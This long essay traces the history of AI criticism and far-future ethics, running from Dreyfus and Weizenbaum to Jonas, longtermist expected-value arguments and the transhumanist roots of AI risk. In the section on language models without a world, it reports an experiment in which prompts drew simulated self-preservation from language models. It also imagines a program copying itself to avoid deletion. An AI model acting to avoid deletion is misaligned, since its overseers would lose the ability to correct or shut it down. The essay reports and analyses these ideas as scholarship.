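Simon had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, found that Newell and Simon's chess program had lost its last official game to a ten-year-old novice. Work on translation and problem solving had also stalled after early success with simple cases. He compared researchers who called these early successes progress to a man who climbs a tree and claims to be nearer the moon.

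Dreyfus's explanation began with a chess player whom Simon had recorded thinking aloud. The player says he notices that a rook is undefended, and only then works through the possible moves. Dreyfus called this second stage "counting out", and he agreed that computers could do it. But he thought the player had found the rook because the whole board, at the edge of his attention, made that corner look promising, not because he had examined every piece in turn. Dreyfus thought people understand language in a similar way. "Stand near me" means one distance to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, and the listener works out the distance only as precisely as the situation requires.

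Could a programmer write down what the listener knows? Dreyfus answered with a horse race. A program can weigh each horse's age, jockey and past performance, but today the favourite may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner. A program that checked every such possibility would never finish, and one that ignored them would sometimes miss the fact that decided the race. His argument, put together from the paper, runs:

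1. A symbolic program handles separate, explicit facts by explicit rules.
2. An endless number of facts might bear on an everyday problem.
3. The program therefore needs rules for picking out the relevant facts, and further rules for applying those, without end, unless a programmer does the picking in advance.
4. People escape this regress because they are already pursuing something, and their needs make some things stand out.
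5. So symbolic AI will succeed where a programmer can specify everything that matters, as in draughts, and stall elsewhere.

### Hammers and galleries

In 1965 Dreyfus drew his philosophy from Pascal, Wittgenstein, Michael Polanyi and Aron Gurwitsch, a follower of Husserl. His bibliography listed neither Heidegger nor Merleau-Ponty, who became central in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

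Dreyfus drew more on Heidegger's *Being and Time* than on his later critique of technology. A carpenter at work uses her hammer without first perceiving an object of a certain weight and inferring a use for it. The hammer makes sense to her through the nails, the boards, the house and the people who need somewhere to live. Heidegger called such a web of purposes a world. Dreyfus concluded that nobody could build a world by piling up facts about hammers, because a fact is relevant only to someone already involved in a world. He took from Merleau-Ponty the idea that much of this involvement is bodily. For example, a visitor to a gallery steps back from a large painting until it looks right, without calculating the distance.

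Dreyfus thought that skill works the same way. A learner driver changes gear at a speed set by a rule, while an experienced driver changes by feel and would drive worse by consulting the rule. One objection is that the experienced driver's brain still follows rules, only faster and unconsciously. Dreyfus had replied in 1965 that a chemical solution reaches equilibrium without solving the equations that describe it. That is a good reply, but a computer can still solve the equations. Dreyfus admitted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the brain as a physical system, but he dismissed the idea because nobody knew the equations and the calculation would take too long. This argument depended on the limits of engineering, which Heidegger's philosophy could not establish.

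### Lunch at MIT

Newell and Simon criticised the RAND paper vigorously. Seymour Papert of MIT drafted a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), with a chapter headed "Liars?" on whether Simon had hidden his difficulties. Dreyfus had written that no program could play even amateur chess. In 1967 he lost a game to a program by Richard Greenblatt, an MIT programmer, and AI researchers enjoyed the result. Dreyfus was teaching at MIT at the time. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist there who disagreed with him, later recalled being the only member of the AI community willing to be seen eating lunch with him.

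Dreyfus had written that the researchers' optimism bordered on self-delusion, but some of them were already working on a problem related to his. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, which is how a program that changes one fact can determine which others stay the same without checking them all. Dreyfus took such problems as signs of a limit to AI, but McCarthy and Hayes treated this one as a problem for research.

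### Weizenbaum's refusals

Weizenbaum's own unease came from how people reacted to ELIZA, a program he published in 1966 that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a patient's statements into questions. His secretary knew that it understood nothing, yet she treated her exchanges with it as private, and some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy.

In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), Weizenbaum complained that people let technology determine which questions they asked. When they heard of a plan for huge data banks, they asked how to make the data banks safe, while a simpler person would ask whether anyone needed them. He also worried about responsibility. Teams of programmers had spent years patching together military systems, such as those that selected targets in Vietnam, then moved on to other work. Officers relied on the results although nobody understood the whole of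 any such system, so, Weizenbaum wrote, "No human is any longer responsible for 'what the machine says.'"

Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) has a chapter called "Against the Imperialism of Instrumental Reason". He accepted calculation as one way of understanding the world but objected to treating it as the only one. He argued that people who do so turn a conflict over values into a technical problem, and then lose the ability to refuse. Lecturers at the University of St Andrews retell one of his examples in a text with the same title as the book. Scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam but did not think a moral objection was enough, so they suggested the widespread use of landmines instead.

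Weizenbaum wanted people to refuse two kinds of computer application. He called it obscene to replace a person with a computer in tasks that require respect, understanding or love, such as psychotherapy. He also opposed projects with irreversible side effects that nobody could fully foresee, unless the project met a pressing need that could not be met any other way. He put automatic speech recognition in this second group, and expected governments to use it to listen to private conversations.

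The book draws openly on continental critics. Weizenbaum names Ellul, the American historian of technology Lewis Mumford, and Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who had studied with Heidegger, among the writers alarmed by the unchecked advance of science. He quotes Arendt on Pentagon planners who calculated instead of judging. He took the idea of instrumental reason from Horkheimer and quotes *Eclipse of Reason* on how justice and happiness lost their roots in reason. Mumford read the whole manuscript, and Zachary Loeb, a historian of technology, uses Weizenbaum's letters to Mumford to argue that Weizenbaum belonged to a community of critics and was not a lone prophet. Weizenbaum did not adopt Ellul's fatalism, though. In 1972 he had called technology a nightmare that only appears to have its own inevitable logic, and he thought it immoral to build something because someone else would build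 it anyway.

Some readers in the field understood Weizenbaum. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, described the book as about tasks that only humans ought to do, and thought that even fellow experts could use the challenge to sharpen their moral criteria. McCarthy was hostile. He thought that moralising that was both vehement and vague invited abuse by the authorities, a fair worry about a book that calls some research obscene. He also thought Weizenbaum was claiming that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum (1976) replied that this was a misreading and that his main point was that no single way of seeing the world is sufficient.

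The misreading is understandable, because Weizenbaum did set one limit on computer intelligence. He wrote that however intelligent computers became, theirs would be "an intelligence alien to genuine human problems and concerns". But he thought this was a reason to keep computers from making certain decisions, even if they could make them well. He considered it obscene even to ask, as McCarthy had, what a judge knows that nobody could tell a computer.

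### The question neither man asked

Dreyfus wrote about the limits of what machines can do, and Weizenbaum about which tasks they should not be given. Neither asked what a very capable machine might do against its builders' wishes, the question on which AI alignment would later depend. A reader persuaded by Dreyfus had little reason to ask it, since Dreyfus held that no digital computer would become capable enough.

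Weizenbaum came closer to the later argument about losing control of AI. In 1972 he quoted a 1960 article by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned that human criticism of a fast machine might come too late to matter. The same article says that people who start a machine they cannot easily stop had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. Writers on alignment have often quoted that remark, but Weizenbaum passed over it. He used Wiener to explain why people could neither understand nor change their large systems. He feared that people would become unable to abandon such systems, even though the systems had no goals of their own. If he had combined the two passages, he would have had much of the later argument.

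### Heidegger in the office, Foucault in the lab

Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, one of the most admired symbolic AI programs, which carried out typed instructions to move simulated blocks around a table. He came to doubt that the approach would work outside this simulated setting, partly through conversations with Dreyfus. He and Fernando Flores, a former finance minister of Chile, wrote *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), which drew on Heidegger and his student Hans-Georg Gadamer, a philosopher of interpretation.

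Winograd and Flores agreed with Dreyfus about symbolic AI but asked what to build instead. A writer at a word processor attends to the sentence and notices the keyboard only when a letter fails to appear. They called this a breakdown, and advised designers to anticipate breakdowns rather than try to make the machine understand. They also thought that office work consists largely of requests and promises. Flores's company sold a program called The Coordinator, which had users label their messages as requests or promises and tracked whether users kept their promises. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox, objected that such labels help managers discipline their staff. This use fits awkwardly with the design's origins in Heidegger, who criticized modern technology for treating everything, including people, as stock to be managed.

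Winograd also shared Weizenbaum's political concerns. *Against the Power of Computers and the Destruction of Reason* (Fuchs-Kittowski, 2023) lists both among the founders of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an American group that campaigned against military reliance on computers.

Philip Agre tried to change AI from within the field. As a doctoral student at MIT in the 1980s, he noticed that people carry out ordinary routines, such as making breakfast, with much less planning than AI researchers assumed. He and David Chapman wrote Pengi, a program that played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. Pengi represented things by their current role, such as the bee chasing the penguin, and kept no complete map of the maze. This resembles the way Heidegger's carpenter deals with a hammer through its use.

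In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* (1997), Agre wrote that his training had taught him to read any text as a specification for a mechanism, so at first he could not follow philosophy or anthropology at all. Reading Michel Foucault, the French historian of systems of thought, helped him see his own field's language as one way of talking among others. But he found it hard to bring this lesson to his colleagues. AI researchers used words such as "planning" in a precise sense when they wrote programs and in a loose sense when they described people. If Agre offered an alternative to planning, his colleagues could stretch the loose sense to cover the alternative too. They would accept an objection only if it came as a program that worked better, and then they no longer saw it as an objection to their assumptions. Agre, who had left AI research by then, concluded that a critical technical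 practice would need people with "one foot planted in the craft work of design" and the other in critique.

Engineers could reach similar designs without Heidegger. Rodney Brooks built robots at MIT that moved about without a detailed internal model of the room. In 1991 he acknowledged that his approach resembled work inspired by Heidegger, but said that Heidegger had not inspired his own.

### The boundary in 2026

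Dreyfus made his prediction easy to check by including a table of intelligent activities and the programs suited to each. He entered "None" for riddles, the translation of natural languages and the recognition of varied and distorted patterns, all of which computers now do. He also quoted the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who argued that no imaginable program could tell that the "pen" in "The box was in the pen" is a playpen when a child has been looking for his toy box, but an ordinary chatbot now gets this right.

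Hubert Dreyfus put chess, go and proofs in the harder parts of mathematics in a category where he thought digital computers could make only limited progress, because people also use intuition. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A year later, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six new problems, enough for a gold medal, and AI systems have since proved results new to mathematicians.

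Dreyfus had recommended partnerships in which a person finds the promising area and a machine works out the details. The systems that reached the gold-medal standard in 2025 started from the official problem statements and found the promising area without a human partner. Dreyfus stated his prediction as a claim about digital computers, and that claim was wrong.

Dreyfus's diagnosis of symbolic AI has held up much better. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down common sense as explicit statements, and after decades and millions of entries it had not produced a machine with common sense. Today's systems succeed without anyone writing down the rules for what is relevant. Engineers instead train a network on examples by adjusting billions of numbers. In 1965 Dreyfus quoted with approval the engineer Claude Shannon's hope for a computer that worked with "patterns, concepts, and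 vague similarities". That describes a neural network fairly well, except that Dreyfus thought such a machine could not be digital.

Hubert Dreyfus saw the shift to neural networks coming. In the late 1980s, he and his brother Stuart contrasted researchers who manipulated symbols with those who simulated neurons, and treated the second group as heirs of a more holistic view of the mind. But they suspected that a network would need something like a human body and human needs before it could generalise as people do. Language models have neither, yet they generalise well enough to translate a joke or find a proof.

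### Language models without a world

One reply is that these models have a world only secondhand, through the human writing they learn from. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, build a new version of Dreyfus's argument on this idea. A language model learns how words relate to other words, and those relations carry traces of how people live among things. But the model has no past or future and nothing to care about, so nothing in its design prevents it from producing fluent falsehoods. If someone asks how Galileo's lessons influenced Aristotle, the model may describe the influence, although Aristotle lived some nineteen centuries before Galileo. The same model may give both men's dates correctly when asked.

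Ackermann and Emanuilov concede that newer models are less likely to make this mistake, but they say that added training only masks the defect. This makes the claim hard to test, because they can explain any success as masking. Some of their other examples have dated quickly. They report that models often cannot explain why a television stopped responding after someone spilled coffee on the remote control, which current models explain easily. A model can also decline to answer by writing "I don't know", though they say it never can because it must always produce another word.

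Their argument is stronger if it is about stakes rather than ability. A carpenter who misjudges a beam may be hurt, while a model loses nothing by giving a wrong answer. That difference may matter to whether the model understands anything, and Weizenbaum would have thought it reason enough not to let a model serve as a judge. But it offers much less reassurance about what the model might do. In an experiment with twelve language models, Ackermann and Emanuilov found that long prompts could bring out what they call simulated "self-preservation". If a program with access to real machines copied itself to avoid deletion, its owners would have the same problem whether or not it cared about surviving.

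## 1979–2022: Two ethics of the far future

How bad it would be to lose control of a machine depends partly on what the living owe to people who do not exist yet. In 1984, English readers got two answers, from a translation of Hans Jonas's *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German five years earlier, and from *Reasons and Persons* by the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit. Both thought the harm of human extinction would go far beyond the deaths of everyone alive. Jonas based this view on a theory of what life is, while Parfit's reasoning rested mainly on how much history might still lie ahead.

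Jonas was a German Jew who had studied under Heidegger, left Germany in 1933 and later taught at the New School in New York. He never forgave Heidegger's support for the Nazis, according to Chernilo's *Responsibility* (2017). After decades of writing in English, Jonas wrote this book in German because it was quicker. It sold more than 200,000 copies in Germany alone, according to *Rethinking Responsibility in a Planetary Age*, and the environmental movement there adopted it.

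### The reach of action

Jonas (1972) began *Technology and Responsibility*, a lecture he gave in Los Angeles, with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* in which man ploughs the Earth year after year, but the Earth is deathless and does not tire. Jonas took the lines as evidence that people could once assume they were able to harm one another but not nature as a whole. Ethics therefore dealt with neighbours, and nobody blamed a well-meaning man for what followed from his act a century later. Modern technology made that assumption false, since a fishing fleet can now empty a fishery that people not yet born would have used. Such effects spread, add up and often cannot be reversed. People's power to act has also outgrown their ability to predict the consequences, and Jonas thought this ignorance was itself a reason for restraint.

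Jonas then applied Kant's test to the new situation. Kant asked whether a person could will, without contradiction, that everyone act on the same principle. Lying promises fail this test, because if everyone made them, nobody would believe a promise. But there is no contradiction in humanity coming to an end, or in one generation securing its happiness by means that prevent the next from existing. So Jonas proposed another imperative, meant more for public policy than for private conduct, which requires the effects of an action to be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life".

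Jonas thought humanity ought to continue even if unhappiness always outweighed happiness. His imperative also requires that human life be "genuine." He worried about drugs and brain electrodes that would make people content without anything to be content about, and a population kept in that state would survive without satisfying the imperative.

### The newborn

Jonas's model for this kind of responsibility was a newborn child, whose breathing alone, he thought, shows the adults nearby that they ought to look after it. According to Theis (2019), in *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung*, Jonas concluded that the duty runs one way, because the child has agreed to nothing and can offer nothing in return. The duty covers the whole of the child's life and allows no breaks. Parents must also bring the child up to bear responsibility in turn. Jonas held statesmen to a similar standard, and said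 that they must do nothing that would stop people like themselves from appearing later.

Unlike a newborn, future people do not yet exist, and Jonas granted that what does not exist has no claim to exist. But he argued that the first duty is to keep responsibility possible, which requires that there be human beings. On this view, a couple who choose not to have children wrong nobody, but a generation that made it impossible to have children would do a very great wrong.

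### The worse forecast

Jonas proposed applying the imperative through what he called the heuristics of fear. He wanted people to imagine in informed detail what a technology might destroy, because they often learn what they value by picturing its loss. When the stakes were ultimate, he gave the bad forecast more weight than the good one, even if both were equally well supported. He counted only well-grounded possibilities of disaster, not fantasies.

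The Claremont Review of Books quotes Hans Jonas's answer to people who laugh at failed predictions of doom. The prophet speaks to prevent the disaster, so it is unjust to mock him when it does not come. The argument is fair, but it also lets an alarmist take credit for preventing any catastrophe that was never going to happen.

The strictest rule in Jonas's doctrine is that nobody may risk the existence or essence of humanity as a whole, whatever the possible gain, because no one is entitled to consent on its behalf. He accepted that everyone who acts gambles a little with other people's interests. A statesman may even risk his country's existence in war to prevent something unbearable, but not to turn tolerable conditions into splendid ones. Most technological gambles are of the second kind, since people take them for the sake of progress.

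Bertrand (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, disputes the common view that Jonas's ethics is an early version of the precautionary principle, the rule in environmental law that lets governments act before they have proof of harm. Officials who apply the principle expect to adjust their measures as the science improves, whereas Jonas did not expect the uncertainty to go away and did not base decisions on probability.

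### The last one per cent

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to disagree. If 99% of today's eight billion people died, the descendants of the remaining 80 million could rebuild. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, so killing everyone could also prevent nearly all of human history.

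In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom tried to count the lives such a war would prevent. He estimated that if people could settle the surrounding galaxies, every second of delay would lose more than 10¹⁴ potential lives, even counting only biological ones. He still concluded that safety mattered more than speed, because the galaxies will last for billions of years. By his reckoning, a delay of ten million years would be worth accepting if it cut existential risk by one percentage point.

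He turned this into a rule of thumb called maxipok: maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He defended it most fully in 2013. He distinguished it from maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. Since extinction is possible whatever people do, someone following maximin would choose whatever would be most enjoyable if the world were about to end.

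### What a hundred dollars buys

In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a strict form of longtermism, the view that which actions are best depends largely on their effects on the far future. They take the far future to begin about a century from now. Their benchmark for doing good sooner is distributing bednets against malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

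They then need the expected number of future people. Unlikely scenarios can greatly increase this number. A 1% chance that a trillion people per century live for 100 million years adds a hundred times as many expected people as the certainty of ten billion per century for a million years. Their main estimate is 10²⁴ future lives. They also repeat the calculation with 10¹⁸ and with 10¹⁴, the estimate if nobody ever settles space and no digital minds ever exist. The table gives their estimates of lives saved per $100.

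| Use of the money | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's past survey of large asteroids | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Health systems that can stop pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The AI row comes from two guesses. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, well below the 1–10% they report as typical of expert opinion, and they assume that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. The spending would therefore lower the risk by one in 100,000. Multiplying by 10¹⁴ lives gives a billion lives for $1 billion, or 100 per $100.

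On the smallest estimate of the future's size, AI is the only remaining opportunity in the table that beats bednets, though they admit to having no hard quantitative evidence for it. The asteroid figures are the best supported, but further asteroid detection beats bednets only if the future is very large. They reply that a sceptic needs extreme numbers to bring AI below bednets. With 10¹⁴ future lives, the chance of catastrophe and the share of that risk that $1 billion removes would both have to be about 0.001%, which gives 0.001 lives saved per $100. They call that combination unreasonable but concede that the point is contentious.

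They also consider a would-be longtermist in the Middle Ages, who might have backed the violent spread of Christianity because the benefits of science had never occurred to anyone. They answer that a careful reasoner includes an entry for "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of". But that entry needs a probability and a value, and the medieval longtermist could not have supplied either.

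### One decision, worked twice

Suppose a laboratory has bred a soil bacterium that makes poor land fertile. It has a 90% chance of saving 100 million people from famine and a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the world's soil and killing everyone.

The expected benefit is 0.9 × 100 million, or 90 million lives. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the expected loss is 8,000 lives and officials should release the bacterium. Adding 10¹⁴ future lives raises the expected loss to about 100 million, so refusing is narrowly better. With 10²⁴ future lives, the expected loss is 10¹⁸, and the expected benefit is negligible by comparison. Jonas would refuse without calculating, because releasing the bacterium risks humanity for the sake of an improvement.

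If the risk falls to one in a billion, the expected loss with 10¹⁴ future lives is 100,000 lives, and expected value favours release. With 10²⁴ future lives, the expected loss is still 10¹⁵, and the officials should still refuse. Anyone who accepts the larger figure will therefore turn down almost every gamble that Jonas forbids, until the risk drops below about one in eleven quadrillion. Jonas would refuse again if the danger was well grounded rather than a fantasy, but he gave no numerical threshold for telling the two apart.

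The verdicts differ if the bacterium also lowers another extinction risk. Suppose famine could start a war that kills everyone, and the bacterium cuts the chance of this from five in a million to two in a million. The bacterium adds its own risk of one in a million, so the total falls from five in a million to three. With 10¹⁴ future lives, that reduction is worth 200 million lives, in addition to the 90 million. Expected value and maxipok both favour release.

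Jonas's ban, read literally, forbids releasing the bacterium, because the officials would be staking humanity on it. But refusing leaves humanity in greater danger, and giving priority to the bad forecast does not help when both forecasts are bad. Jonas's remark that a statesman may gamble to avert an evil, but not to gain a good, favours release, though he did not extend that permission to gambles with humanity as a whole. A sensible follower of Jonas would probably approve the release, since the imperative is meant to ensure that humanity continues. That follower would then be comparing probabilities, and in this case Jonas's rule would be hard to tell from maxipok.

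The two ethics also disagree about who should survive, and that disagreement cannot be repaired in the same way. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" for any descendants of comparable moral status, including non-biological ones. The largest future they tabulate, with 10⁴⁵ lives, is one of digital minds spread across the Milky Way. They put a biological future at 10³⁶ lives, so a total utilitarian, who judges outcomes by the sum of welfare, could have strong reason to prefer the digital one. Jonas would reject a plan to replace human beings with software even if it carried no risk of extinction. A total utilitarian would also think extinction better than a future of lasting misery, and Jonas would not.

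### From "is" to "ought"

Jonas needed a reason why humanity must continue that did not depend on people being happy. He did not think one was easy to find. "And here is where I get stuck, and where we all get stuck," he told his audience in 1972, because modern science had destroyed the idea that nature contains norms. The argument he published seven years later, which Theis reconstructs, runs roughly as follows:

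1. Living things have purposes. A cat stalks a mouse in order to eat.
2. Human purposes grew out of nature by evolution, so nature must have contained something like purpose before there were minds.
3. Where there is a purpose, achieving it is good and failing is bad.
4. The capacity to have purposes is good in itself, and infinitely better than a world without any.
5. What is good in itself ought to exist, and a being that can hear this demand has a duty to answer it.
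6. Human beings can hear it, so they must preserve life and their own capacity for responsibility.

Theis objects to the second step, the move from saying that organisms pursue ends to saying that matter does, because he thinks the latter makes no sense. The fourth step is also open to doubt. Jonas called it an axiom and admitted in a footnote that it had something of an *argumentum ad hominem* about it, since it relied on a preference his readers already had. Chernilo explains that Jonas also thought anyone who denies the value of purpose is pursuing a purpose in denying it. That may make the person who denies it inconsistent, but it does not show that a world with nobody in it would be worse.

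Valuing the mere possibility of value has a further problem. If things can be good, they can also be bad, and a world of endless suffering would still contain many purposes, nearly all of them thwarted. Jonas needs to explain why such a world is better than none, but he only asserts it as an axiom.

Analytic philosophers, usually citing David Hume or G. E. Moore, make the general objection that no description of what exists can establish what ought to exist. Bertrand thinks this objection doesn't apply to Jonas, whose reasoning is normative throughout and risks being circular. In his view, the real weakness is that Jonas relied on a rational metaphysics he never managed to establish. But longtermists have unproven premises too. Nobody has derived from the facts that a life in the year 100,000 matters as much as a life today. Greaves and MacAskill can instead point to a near-consensus on this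 among moral philosophers, which Jonas could not do for purposes in nature.

### When every option is dangerous

Jonas's rule may be worth keeping even if his metaphysics is not. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, defends it on grounds that a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, could accept. He compares it to buying fire insurance. One adviser says that a house has a one in 10,000 chance of burning down this year, and another says one in 1,000. The owner gives the first adviser a 60% chance of being right and the second 40%. An extra $500,000 of cover costs $200. The combined chance of a fire is 0.6 × 0.0001 + 0.4 × 0.001, or 0.00046, so the cover has an expected value of about $230 and the owner should buy it. She acts on the more pessimistic forecast even though she thinks the other is more likely to be right. Rendall reads Jonas as likewise making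 a claim about what people have reason to do, not what they have reason to believe.

The insurance argument works only if the possible loss is finite. If extinction were infinitely bad, any chance of it would be infinitely bad too. Burning more coal might ruin the climate, but cutting emissions might conceivably cause a depression, then militarist governments, then nuclear war. Both policies would have an infinite expected loss, so a government could not use expected loss to choose between them. Rendall therefore treats extinction as an enormous but finite loss. The probabilities then matter, and burning more coal is much more likely to lead to disaster.

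He still wants governments to rule out apocalyptic gambles rather than calculate each time, because people who calculate will be tempted to take them lightly. To avoid paralysis, he limits the ban to a few dangers with a well-understood cause, such as climate change and nuclear war. Jonas himself also counted nuclear reactors as an apocalyptic threat. A country that closes its reactors and burns coal instead reduces one danger Jonas feared but worsens another, climate change.

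For Jonas, the duty to preserve humanity was absolute. Rendall keeps the policy as a rule that people adopt because it usually gives good results, so it can have exceptions when it does not. The bacterium that prevents a war would be a strong candidate for an exception. Rendall also accepts that his short list of apocalyptic dangers may grow, which would make the rule far more restrictive. He replies that in such a world the fault might lie with technological development and not with the rule.

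### Small chances and missing totals

Longtermists also face a problem like the one in Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that any chance of eternal bliss outweighs every earthly loss. With 10²⁴ lives at stake, spending that lowers the risk of extinction by one part in 10²² saves a hundred lives in expectation, so it beats saving 99 people for certain. Critics call a theory fanatical if it lets tiny chances of vast benefits override everything else.

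A 5% risk from AI is not a tiny probability for a society, but a single donor can reduce such a risk only by a tiny amount. Greaves and MacAskill give an example in which spending $1 billion cuts the chance of an asteroid collision by one in 120,000, so a gift of $10,000 would cut it by one in 12 billion. They think the donor should reason much as the society does, but acknowledge that their argument may depend on how one treats very small probabilities. Jonas's requirement that dangers be well grounded would exclude some of these cases, but someone would still have to judge which dangers qualify.

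Wilkinson's *The unexpected value of the future* (2022) raises a stranger difficulty, that the expected value of the future may not exist. He illustrates it with the Pasadena game, in which a player gains 2 with probability 1/2, loses 2 with probability 1/4, gains 8/3 with probability 1/8, and so on forever. The game's expected value should be the sum 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on. Added in that order, the running total approaches 0.69. If two losses follow each gain, so that the series begins 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3, it approaches 0.35. Other orders can give any total, and nothing about the game makes one order correct.

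If there is any chance that someone will one day play such a game for moral stakes, the expected value of the whole future is undefined. Wilkinson admits that one might know that nobody ever will. He puts more weight on a model of civilisations that spread and reproduce after the point where present evidence runs out, and he argues that the evidence supports a distribution with the same problem there. An agent who used only expected value could then never rank one option above another.

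The calculations about the bacterium avoided this problem because they assumed a fixed number of future lives. Wilkinson still defends longtermism. He proposes an extension of expected value theory that restores the comparisons and, he argues, supports an even stronger form of the view. He also notes that risk aversion could solve the problem, though it might undermine longtermism. The problem doesn't affect Jonas's ban, which doesn't depend on calculating a total, but the ban doesn't help in choosing between two ways of making extinction less likely.

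### Who speaks for the unborn

Both sides saw that future people cannot vote. "The non-existent has no lobby, and the unborn are powerless," Jonas said in 1972. In the later book, he wondered whether only a benign tyranny could impose the necessary sacrifices, perhaps with the help of what Plato called a noble lie. Several critics have therefore called him an eco-authoritarian. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, thinks they misread him. He reads the talk of tyranny as a frightening forecast, which Jonas meant to push people to change by choice while they still could. Dinneen may be right, but it is understandable that readers take Jonas literally, since he discusses the uses of deception. Greaves and MacAskill suggest a milder measure, a public investment fund whose constitution would commit it to the far future.

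Longtermists have much in common with Jonas but have not generally claimed him as a forerunner. Translating "longtermism" into German using his vocabulary of responsibility for the future would be misleading, because Jonas asked the living to ensure that genuine human life can go on, while longtermists usually want the future to be as good as possible, which is a much larger demand. Dieter Birnbacher, a German utilitarian who published a book on responsibility for future generations in 1988, is closer to them, but his terms would make longtermism sound more utilitarian than it has to be.

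Rendall cites Jonas, Birnbacher and Bostrom within a few pages of one another, so the two literatures can be read together. When Greaves and MacAskill list precedents for their argument, they name Bostrom and the philosopher Nick Beckstead and cite nothing earlier than 2003. Bostrom knew of Jonas but classed him among the "bioconservatives", a name that supporters of using technology to enhance humans gave their opponents.

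## 1988–2005: Transhumanism, the German enhancement quarrel and the roots of AI risk

The term "bioconservative" comes from a dispute over whether people should use technology to redesign themselves. Transhumanists favour extending human capacities and lifespan beyond present limits, while bioconservatives object to altering human nature in this way. Most of the dispute was about genes, but transhumanists were also among the first to organise around the idea that a machine might become too clever for its makers to control. Bostrom and others who later founded the field of AI risk therefore first dealt with continental philosophers as opponents in this dispute.

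### The last invention

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

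Good's definition is compatible with either an explosion or steady progress, depending on how hard each improvement is to find. Suppose the first machine takes two years to design a successor that works twice as fast. If later improvements are no harder to find, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and the whole series fits within four years. If each improvement is twice as hard as the last, every step takes two years and progress is steady.

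Good added that the machine would be the last necessary invention only if it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) quotes the passage but stops just before this condition, although Bostrom later wrote a book about keeping such a machine under control.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge took up the idea in 1993. He predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon after. The human era had not ended by 2023, but several companies were by then trying to build such intelligence.

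### The extropians

The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s. Bell and Taillandier's *Cosmos-Politanism* traces the ideas back to two British socialists of the 1920s, J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, who expected scientists to take charge of human evolution and thought that capitalism would have to end first. By the late 1980s the movement was centred in the United States and had come to favour capitalism.

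In 1988 Max O'Connor and Tom W. Bell, two students at the University of Southern California, published the first issue of *Extropy*, a magazine whose title was meant as the opposite of entropy. O'Connor, a British philosopher, renamed himself Max More as a reminder to keep improving, and Bell wrote as Tom Morrow. More drew on Nietzsche, the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand, and he distrusted every political organisation, including libertarian parties. Bell wanted to found a community in international waters, where no state could tax it.

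The extropians' mailing list probably mattered more than the magazine. Bostrom thought its best discussions were far ahead of anything in print, though he says the quality varied greatly. In 1998 Bostrom and the British utilitarian David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which was open to people of any politics and meant to be more acceptable to universities. By 2005 it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries.

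Eliezer Yudkowsky, who joined the extropian list as a teenager and never went to university, at first hoped to bring about superintelligence as fast as possible. He then became convinced that an AI would probably be lethal unless someone had carefully designed it to be friendly. He argued that simple rules, such as the three laws Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots, would have deadly side effects. For instance, a machine forbidden to let anyone come to harm might lock everybody indoors. Yudkowsky proposed building an AI that would work out what people would decide if they were better informed and better at reflecting, and then act on that. He left open what it should do if well-informed people still disagreed.

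Bostrom published his definition of existential risk in 2002 in the transhumanist movement's online journal, and the definition reflects the movement's ideas. It refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than human beings, so it includes posthuman descendants. His list of catastrophes included "crunches", in which people survive but can never become posthuman. Jonas, who wanted genuine human life to go on, might have considered a permanent worldwide ban on enhancement a success, but under Bostrom's definition it might qualify as an existential catastrophe.

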